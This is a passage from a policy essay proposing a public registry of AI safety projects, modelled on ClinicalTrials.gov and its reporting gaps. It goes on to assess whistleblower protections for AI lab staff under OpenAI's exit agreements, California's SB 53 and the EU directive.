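American law already makes drug companies list some of their research before they know the results. Under a 2007 act, the organisation in charge of certain trials of drugs, biological products or medical devices must register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, and later submit a summary of the results. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site in July 2024 did not fall under these requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The law leaves out the earliest drug trials (phase 1), for example, and studies in which researchers only observe patients.

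Trial results are generally due within a year of the primary completion date. They go into standard tables showing how many people took part and dropped out, what happened to them, and what harmful effects they suffered. The lawyer Gottfried (2026) notes in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* that the reporting rules impose no requirements on how a company designs or conducts its trials.

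In March 2026 the American drug regulator, the FDA (2026), messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared to owe results from over 3,000 trials. By the FDA's count, 29.6 percent of the trials that were probably required by law to report results had none on the site, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The campaign group TranspariMED cites an independent tracker that puts the missing share at 21.5 percent.

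Results missing from a registry may have been reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials at seven universities, some of which the law may not have covered. Only 46 percent had posted summary results on the registry. Within five years of completion, however, 81 percent had reported results somewhere, mostly in journal articles, while about a fifth had reported none.

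Nobody could calculate these disappointing figures without a registry. AI has no comparable list of projects, so the share of safety projects with no published results could be 20 percent or 90 percent. Outsiders can also use a registry without waiting for the government. The Bennett Institute at Oxford University runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that names overdue trials and ranks the organisations responsible, because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance.

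The FDA can seek fines, court orders or criminal prosecution, but it usually starts with a letter. In *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, Russo (2026) reports that the agency sent formal noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October 2026. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, says that simple reminders from regulators have worked well in Europe, and he expected the March messages to prompt the release of hundreds of missing results.

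*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites an earlier finding that some teams deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. Similarly, a laboratory could leave a safety project on an AI registry with no one working on it. The registry would therefore need to collect annual figures for each project's staffing and compute use.

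Registration would suit some AI safety research much better than the rest. A test of whether a new model can break into a computer network resembles a drug trial, because the researchers can write down the question, the method and the measure of success before they start. They could report the scores in a standard table and leave out details that would help an attacker. An interpretability project may change its question every few weeks, and its researchers may not know what counts as a result until they see one. A registry could record that such a project exists and, later, that it has ended, but should not require a table of outcomes. It could also leave out small exploratory studies, as the American law leaves out phase 1 trials.

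The larger difficulty is that drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a drug, whereas AI companies can usually choose whether to do a safety study. If a company had to publish every result, it might avoid studies that could embarrass it, and a rule meant to reveal shelved research would instead stop the research from being done. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring publication mainly for tests that companies must do anyway or have publicly promised. For voluntary research, it would be safer to require only the short yearly entry. A registry also can't show research that nobody proposed, so counts like Strauss's would still be useful for finding neglected subjects.

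### When staff speak

Outsiders learned about the Superalignment team's compute shortfall from people who had worked at OpenAI or knew the team, not from its papers. Staff can explain gaps in a company's published research, but the company can discourage them from speaking.

Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company. Employees could also lose the shares for refusing to sign, and the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or was not allowed to voice them. Similarly, when a laboratory doesn't publish its work, outsiders can't tell whether a project is active or has been dropped.

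Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who later described the shrinking of its AGI safety staff, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not take their shares away, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. This makes their silence since 2024 somewhat better evidence that they have nothing to add, though they must still keep confidential information secret. Researchers elsewhere may be under similar pressure, as the lifetime clause at Google DeepMind shows. Current staff also have their jobs to consider, especially at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

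California's SB 53 has given some of these employees legal protection since 1 January 2026. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at a developer of the most advanced models. The developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, or use a contract to stop them. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

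The law protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention reports to newspapers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

SB 53 would probably not help a researcher who lost her compute for a study of lonely people's dependence on chatbots, because the danger is not catastrophic as the law defines it and the company is free to drop the study. A colleague who tests whether models can help with biological weapons would be in a stronger position if managers cancelled the tests and released the model anyway.

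The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. Its 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 these have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and companies can't remove its protection by contract. People may also go to the press if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit (usually three months), or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

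The directive protects people only when they report a breach of the law, and shelving a study is rarely a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee could therefore rely on the directive to report that a company had stopped its required tests, but not that it had quietly closed an interpretability team, unless the law required that team's work.

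SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a company's framework promises a particular kind of safety test before each release and the company then drops the test, an employee whose job covers those risks can report the violation without having to prove that anyone is in danger. Employees are therefore better protected at companies that make specific promises, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.
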